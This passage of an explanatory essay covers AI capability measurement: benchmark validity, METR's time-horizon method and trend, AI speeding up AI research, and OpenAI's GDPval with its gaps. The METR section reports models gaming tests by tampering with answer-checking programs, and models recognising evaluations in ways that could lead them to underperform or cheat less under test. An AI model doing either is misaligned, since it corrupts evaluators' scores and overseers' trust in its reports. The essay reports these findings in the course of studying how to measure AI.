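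AI models' abilities do show some correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found that many capabilities rise with the amount of computing used to train a model. This might reflect something like *g*, but it might also arise because larger models get better at everything in their training data. In that case, the correlation could disappear once developers train heavily for particular skills. Scores for two models cannot settle the question, because measuring correlations among ten abilities requires data from many more models.

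The difficulty of measuring abilities is older than language models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which are qualities that researchers infer from performance on tasks. It is clear what counts as winning a chess game, but much less clear which tasks would show that a machine can reason. A test of reasoning therefore needs separate evidence that it measures reasoning.

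Psychologists have two standard checks on whether a test measures the ability it is named for. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities give distinct results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If a test called "reasoning" ranks models in the same order as a test of factual recall, but in a different order from other reasoning tests, its name is probably wrong.

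Many benchmark designers do not provide enough evidence of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that presented language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Expert reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it contained and how its designers scored them. They found problems in all three areas that weaken conclusions drawn from the scores. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests when comparing models, so some of the differences they reported may be due to chance. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for designers, which covers how to define what they want to measure and how to show that their tasks represent it.

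In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related criticism of a headline in the journal Nature announcing this. She writes that the claim rests on particular benchmarks and that readers should take it "with a large grain of salt". A model's score on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its title shows how it did on those passages and questions, but it takes more evidence to conclude that the model understands what it reads in the way a person with the same score would.

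The ten-ability test avoids some of these problems. Hendrycks and colleagues define each ability in advance, test it in several ways and tell graders to reword questions in case a model has memorised the answers. But many of their pass marks use existing benchmarks, including MATH and several reading tests, so any flaws in those benchmarks affect the AGI score.

### The case that AGI already exists

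Some researchers think these measurements set the wrong standard. In the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems are already generally intelligent. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego.

They start from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and argue that today's AI would have satisfied him. They also point to the range of things that one system can now do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as calling the conclusion "straightforward" once people make fair comparisons and avoid "anthropocentric biases". They argue that it would be unfair to deny that a machine is intelligent because it has gaps or makes errors, since no person has mastered every subject and people make mistakes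 all the time.

This is a serious challenge to the 57% score. A person with profound amnesia can still reason, talk and solve new problems, and few people would say that such a person lacks general intelligence. By that standard, a zero for memory storage does not rule out general intelligence in a machine. However, the same person could not do most jobs without help. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that machines have general intelligence, even if those machines are far from able to do all human work.

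*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, makes a similar distinction. It objects that Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as though they meant the same thing. A system might be generally intelligent without being what AI companies mean by AGI, which for OpenAI involved outperforming people at most valuable work. The blogger disputes some details of their argument but thinks the question itself is the larger problem.

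Researchers had a similar argument in 2023, when a group at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares the responses to that claim with psychologists' long dispute over *g*. Some psychologists think *g* is a real property of the mind, while others regard it as a convenient summary of correlated test scores. If the second view holds for machines, the choice of tests and weights would depend largely on what the scores are for, and someone measuring automation would have to choose tasks from people's jobs.

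## METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models on software and research tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

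Forecasters like time horizons because, unlike percentage scores, they have no maximum. A horizon can keep growing from minutes to months, which makes it look as though models are progressing from small tasks to whole jobs.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with full instructions and a result that software can check. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

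METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains where such times come from. METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Leaving out people who failed probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the professionals start without the background knowledge an employee would have, and METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who does such work every day. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

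METR then tunes a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks and runs the model on the full set. It now runs each task six times, down from around eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of 1/2. Each doubling of *t* divides the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

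A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

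Marcus objects to using human time to measure difficulty at all, and the statistician William Fithian found that the relationship between the two is uneven. His paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made almost no difference to how hard they were for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption held up fairly well outside that range.

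### Fifty percent and eighty percent

An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also publishes the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

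The two figures together determine the whole curve. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, they are 16 hours at 50%, which is a lower bound, and about 3.1 hours at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.84. The curve then implies these success rates:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
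| 40 hours (a working week) | about 32% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | about 12% |

METR has very few tasks as long as those in the last two rows, so those figures are extrapolated from results on shorter tasks. They are also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the true 50% horizon were 30 hours, which the lower bound allows, the curve would give 46% for a week's work and 26% for a month's. If the 80% horizon were 4 hours, the figure the writer Ramez Naam gives in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the results would be 29% and 9%.

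Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate.

### The trend, and forecasts that extend it

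The 50% horizon has grown from seconds to many hours since 2019. The figures below come from METR, most of them as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
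| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with a larger set of tasks and new estimates for 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time since 2024 came out at 89 days. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, which lowered the values for recent models.)

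Fithian's flat stretch may partly explain why models' time horizons grew so quickly from 4 minutes to 40. It cannot explain the growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the following 14 months, because those task lengths lie beyond the flat stretch.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* interpreted the January data as a tenfold rise in time horizons each year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of developers' spending on computing. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, had been more cautious. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software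 engineering were much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

Forecasts for longer tasks depend heavily on the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to a working month requires a tenfold increase in the horizon, or about 3.3 doublings. Starting in spring 2026, that would take until early 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, mid-2027 if it doubles every four months, and spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months. All three dates are earlier than any of the survey medians for AI that can do every task. But a one-month horizon would mean only that a model completes half of the month-long software tasks that have full specifications and automatic scoring.

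### Why the measure reached its limit

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and it is running out of tasks that models cannot do. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and the human times for long tasks are more likely to be guesses. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise in these results literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

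Cheating can change the result even more than the shortage of hard tasks. A model may get a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. METR uses keyword searches and other language models to find such attempts, then has several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. It must still decide how to count the runs in which a model cheated. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

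The argument for counting a cheating run as a failure is that an employer would not accept the work. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so the low figure this produces may understate its ability. Counting cheating runs as successes, which produces the high figure, treats tampering with a test as programming.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* describes work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents examine 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This is a more direct problem for tests of behaviour than for time horizons, since a model that recognises a programming test still has to write the program. But it could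 affect time horizons if recognising a test led a model to hold back, or to cheat less than it would at work.

On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

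### From long tasks to whole jobs

If a model could reliably do any task that takes a person a month, it would be hard to name an office job that was safe from it. METR's horizons do not support that conclusion even at 160 hours, because the tasks differ from most work in ways that favour the machine. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, which lists differences between its tasks and real ones:

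- Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended the task can be and how much judgement it requires.
- The model never has to work or compete with anyone else.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
- Very few tasks punish mistakes.

The last difference matters in any job where an error can do serious harm. An agent that deletes a customer database and then restores it from a backup could pass a test that checks only the final result, even though the customer would have noticed that the data was missing.

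Automatic scoring also accepts work that people would reject. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. Similarly, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automated tests alone. In its original study, agents also did worse on messier tasks.

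METR accepts most of this. It says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It recommends treating an 8-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in 8 hours, because someone who knows the project would get much more done. It adds that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Witkin also objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative. Such a sample makes the horizon in hours less certain, but it would not by itself produce a rising trend, since METR compares all the models with the same human times.

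The horizon also depends on the kind of work. When METR studied other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Full automation would depend on the shortest horizons. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the time a project takes a human does not predict where AI fails, so human time may be the wrong scale in some fields.

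AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work, which is messier than METR's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from the company's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for impossible requests and faulty tools. He puts the figure for Google at about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times higher than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than his figure for Google.

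Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure time. Naam writes that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR uses. If so, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractors as many as 30, and a 46% success rate would roughly match the prediction from METR's figures. Even a factor of ten leaves the trend-based estimates for 80% success three to four times too high. Forecasters derived those estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points double the horizon, so they are not METR measurements. Naam is more convincing when he says that employers should care about the shorter figure, because the people an AI would replace already know their jobs.

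None of these horizons includes cost, which full automation also depends on. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR measure that does, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget and worse value above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The cost of human labour is very uncertain, and the contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so easy gains were scarce. Even so, AI could do some of the research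 work in this contest but became worse value than people as the budget grew.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Extending the trend assumes that AI will keep improving at about the same rate, which would be too cautious if AI were speeding up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this and published their report on 5 November 2026. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier pace, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

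METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam is less convinced, because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals and because the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access. Mother Jones' *The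 AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on those companies.

The report nevertheless led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are only now catching up with what the companies have been saying for months.

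METR warned that the index, like the time horizon, covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and pointed out that a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, or for colleagues to agree on what to try next.

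Anthropic's staff told METR that research at the company is still done mainly with AI's help rather than by AI alone. This may be because agents' success rates vary widely between tasks, even within the occupation that AI developers know best. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

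## GDPval and the physical work it leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from programming and research. OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a much wider range of paid work, including nursing, law and property management. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare an AI's work with that of an experienced person in the same job. On OpenAI's figures, the best available model won or tied slightly under half of these comparisons in September 2025 and about 85% in April 2026. But every task ends in something a person can produce on a computer, so GDPval contains no physical work.

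### How OpenAI chose the occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, which together account for about 76% of it. Within each sector, OpenAI took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Retail has only four on the list, so the total is 44 occupations.

To decide which occupations were digital, Patwardhan and colleagues used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of three O\*NET ratings, each taken as a fraction of its maximum. A task rated 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 80 out of 100 for relevance gets a weight of 0.7. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight.

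The weights do not measure working hours, which may help explain why registered nurses count as a digital occupation. The wording of the rule also varies. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), counts a task towards the 60% if it involves no physical work or manual labour. On this wording, much of a social worker's day would count, such as talking to a frightened family, although none of that work happens on a computer. This may be why social workers, recreation workers and police supervisors are on the list.

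Patwardhan and colleagues checked their labels against the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's classification of work. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analytical work and lower on manual work, as one would expect. This result supports the ranking of occupations but not the choice of 60% as the cut-off, which OpenAI calls a starting point.

Every occupation gets 30 tasks, however much it matters to the economy. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but both occupations count equally toward the score.

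### One task, from brief to grade

The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 years on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work, often with reference files, and supplied a finished product. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times and checked that someone else in the job could complete it from the information given. Half the tasks take an expert four hours or less, but the longest takes 605 hours.

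OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduces one of them. The model acts as the audio technician for a touring band and draws a one-page stage plan for the venues. The brief lists what each of the five musicians needs. The two singers wear earpieces but also like to hear their voices from loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer sings too, without earpieces, and needs a speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs its own box to connect it to the sound system. The plan must show all of this with icons, under numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

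A good answer requires some knowledge of the trade. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, and the brief puts the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. The bass player's equipment, at stage right, therefore belongs on the left of the page. A plan with the sides reversed could look just as tidy, but a crew following it would set up the band the wrong way round.

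The graders for this task would be other audio technicians. Each grader sees the brief and two or more unlabelled plans, one of them by the professional, and ranks the plans. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the launch, OpenAI had each model attempt every public task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

Graders could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, since Grok's output occasionally included its name. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings.

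How the files looked seems to have influenced the results. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, did particularly well on formatting and layout. It won 48% of comparisons on slides but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so appearance may not explain the whole difference. But GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when OpenAI gave it a longer prompt, mostly instructions to check its formatting.

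### The scores and who reported them

All the percentages in this table come from OpenAI's own tests with human graders.

| Model | Reported | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | by February 2026 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | by April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |
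| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |

The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, the GPT-5.4 figure is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, and the last three are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells some of the models, though it ranked a competitor's model first at the launch.

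OpenAI then stopped publishing a win-or-tie rate for its new models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a score on GDPval-AA, the version that Artificial Analysis runs. The results tables for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had no GDPval score of either kind. One possible reason is that the original measure was close to saturation, since GPT-5.5 scored less than two points higher than GPT-5.4.

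GDPval-AA uses the public tasks but compares models with each other instead of with people. In the version running in February 2026, another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the outputs. This makes testing much cheaper but adds the judge's errors (OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time). Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and gain points by beating other models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, a 254-point lead means winning about 81% of comparisons.

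By late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis table with a rating of 1,866, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830, though their margins of error overlap. These ratings suggest that models have kept improving since OpenAI last reported a percentage. They don't measure how the work compares with a professional's, because no professional takes part. Ratings from different versions also can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,606 in February, but it now sets the scale by fixing a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

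### How to read a win-or-tie rate

Models with similar combined rates of wins and ties can differ considerably in how often they win outright. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, breaks down two of OpenAI's results. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting got 71%, from 50% wins and 21% ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the scores become 67% and 60.5%, and the gap grows from 3 points to 6.5.

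For an employer who only needs work as good as the professional's, the relevant figures are the loss rates, which are close at 26% and 29%. But OpenAI's Charter refers to systems that "outperform" humans, and only wins count towards that. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the professional in most comparisons, and the other model did so in only half.

A win-or-tie rate of 50% also doesn't mean that AI and people are equally good. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the time and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

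The number of tasks limits what GDPval can reveal about any one occupation. Suppose a model gets one verdict on each of an occupation's 30 tasks and scores 74%. The standard error, which measures how far chance in the choice of tasks could move the score, is:

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 30) ≈ 0.08

A standard error of 8 points gives a 95% range from about 58% to 90%. The launch scores rest on the public set, which has only five tasks per occupation, so the standard error for a single occupation could be nearly 20 points. More graders would make the verdict on each task more reliable but would not make the five tasks more representative. Across all 220 public tasks, the standard error is about 3 points at most, so the overall score is fairly solid. A claim that AI had overtaken pharmacists but not yet order clerks would need many more tasks to support it.

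### Epoch AI's comparison of three benchmarks

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other tests of economically valuable work.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Web design, video editing and other visual work |
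| Origin of tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks a list of criteria | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

APEX-Agents tries to reproduce the clutter of an office computer. In one task, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The files include documents about the breach, but also privacy laws from outside the EU and papers about an unrelated client, and the model has to work out which ones matter. GDPval's files, by contrast, contain only what the task requires.

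Models usually fail two-hour tasks on APEX-Agents, which is surprising because they usually match professionals on seven-hour tasks in GDPval. Clutter may explain part of the gap. The designers also used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness also held models back. It offers 79 tools, many of which only repackage ordinary programming tools that models already know how to use.

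The scores also measure different things. On GDPval, a model succeeds if its work is at least as good as one person's, even if both contain mistakes. Grading against a list of criteria can be much stricter. Mowshowitz lists scores of 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which was built by the legal software company Harvey. In Artificial Analysis' version of that test, a document that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. Some human lawyers' drafts might fail too, so a low score does not prove the models are worse than lawyers.

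GDPval has some faults that will get worse with time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks are written as if an earlier date were the present. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. Two of the public tasks already rely on web pages that no longer work properly.

Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. They do not think high scores would show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. They expect people in these jobs to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers have done since coding agents arrived. The tests cannot support a stronger conclusion, because they begin with a finished brief and so provide no evidence about whether AI could also learn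 to do the planning.

### From tasks to jobs

In the stage-plan task, someone had already asked every musician what they wanted to hear and written down the answers, which is part of a working technician's job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested a little of this work by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter briefs and struggled to work out the missing context.

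A job also requires many tasks to go right. Suppose a project needs 20 tasks in a row, a model has a 74% chance of success at each, and the successes are independent. Its chance of completing all 20 is:

0.74²⁰ ≈ 0.0024

That is about 0.2%. To have even a 50% chance, the model would need a success rate of 96.6% on each task.

This figure is much too low as a forecast of real work, because work that loses a comparison is often still usable. When experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the others were for work that was usable but not as good as the professional's. If the same proportions applied to a model with a 74% score, about 7.5% of its work would be unusable, and the chance of 20 usable results in a row would be about 21%.

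People at work also notice mistakes and fix them. If a reviewer sent back every failed task, and the model had the same 74% chance on its second attempt, its chance of completing all 20 tasks would be about 25%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a model that failed because it lacked a skill is likely to fail again.

Successes are not independent in practice. Tasks in one job often need the same skills, so a model that can do the first is more likely to be able to do the rest, which makes a perfect run more likely. But mistakes can also spread, as when a wrong price in the third task goes unnoticed and spoils every calculation after it. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses were for catastrophic failures, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If a model scored 74% and the same proportion of its losses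 were catastrophic, it would have about a one in seven chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 20 tasks.

Checking for such failures uses up much of the time that AI saves. In OpenAI's data, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times as fast as the expert. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that an expert who reviewed GPT-5's work, and redid the task whenever that work wasn't good enough, would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, the expert would be slower than without AI.

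These estimates are rough because experts reported their own working times and the calculation assumes they start over from scratch. But review time would limit the savings even if a model took no time and won every comparison. An expert who still reviewed everything at the same speed would work at most 3.7 times as fast as without the model. Larger savings would require people to review faster or stop checking some of the work.

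Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives some idea of how a model handles a continuous job. The model runs a vending business for a simulated year, and the goal is to finish with as much money as possible. Fable 5.2 did poorly, even though it ranks near the top of GDPval-AA. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, it placed small orders without bulk discounts, paid 40% more for items and struggled with memory. It also treated customers' complaints and suppliers' failures as possible traps set by the testers. The result may therefore understate how well it would run a real business, where complaints are usually genuine.

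### The work outside GDPval

GDPval's selection rules exclude physical work at several stages. The 5% threshold for sectors leaves out construction, transport, farming, hotels and restaurants. The digital threshold then leaves out most hands-on jobs in the remaining sectors. In retail, for example, GDPval includes managers, supervisors, pharmacists and private detectives, but not cashiers or shelf stackers. Finally, the experts wrote only digital tasks for the occupations that qualified, so a nurse's tasks can include writing a care plan but not washing a patient.

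Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. That is roughly a sixth of all US wages, which Mechanize puts at about $18 trillion, although the two figures may not count pay in the same way. The rest cannot all be pay for physical work, because it includes wages from many office jobs that ranked too low in their sector to make the list. Patwardhan and colleagues had wage figures for 831 occupations and a method for labelling them as digital or not, but they do not report what share of US wages goes to occupations below their threshold for digital work.

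The wages of the 44 occupations give a rough idea of how much physical and face-to-face work remains even among jobs that OpenAI classed as digital. At least 14 of them plainly involve a lot of it:

- in health and social care, registered nurses, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers;
- in shops, factories and warehouses, retail supervisors, production supervisors and shipping clerks;
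- in services to the public, counter and rental clerks, concierges, recreation workers, estate agents and brokers;
- police supervisors and audio and video technicians.

Workers in these 14 occupations together earn about $650 billion, or 22% of the wages in all the occupations GDPval covers. Nurses earn half of that. Even if a model scored 100% on GDPval, employers could still need nearly all of these workers.

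OpenAI has become more careful about this limit. In the abstract of the 2025 paper, it wrote that GDPval measures performance on "real-world economically valuable tasks". In the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) wrote "knowledge-work tasks".

Testing machines on physical work is slower and more expensive than testing them on computer work. Researchers can give a thousand copies of a model the same spreadsheet, but a robot takes up space and can break things, and someone has to put every object back before the next attempt. Simulation avoids these problems. In RoboDojo, a public benchmark, an AI model receives camera images and has to control a simulated two-armed robot.

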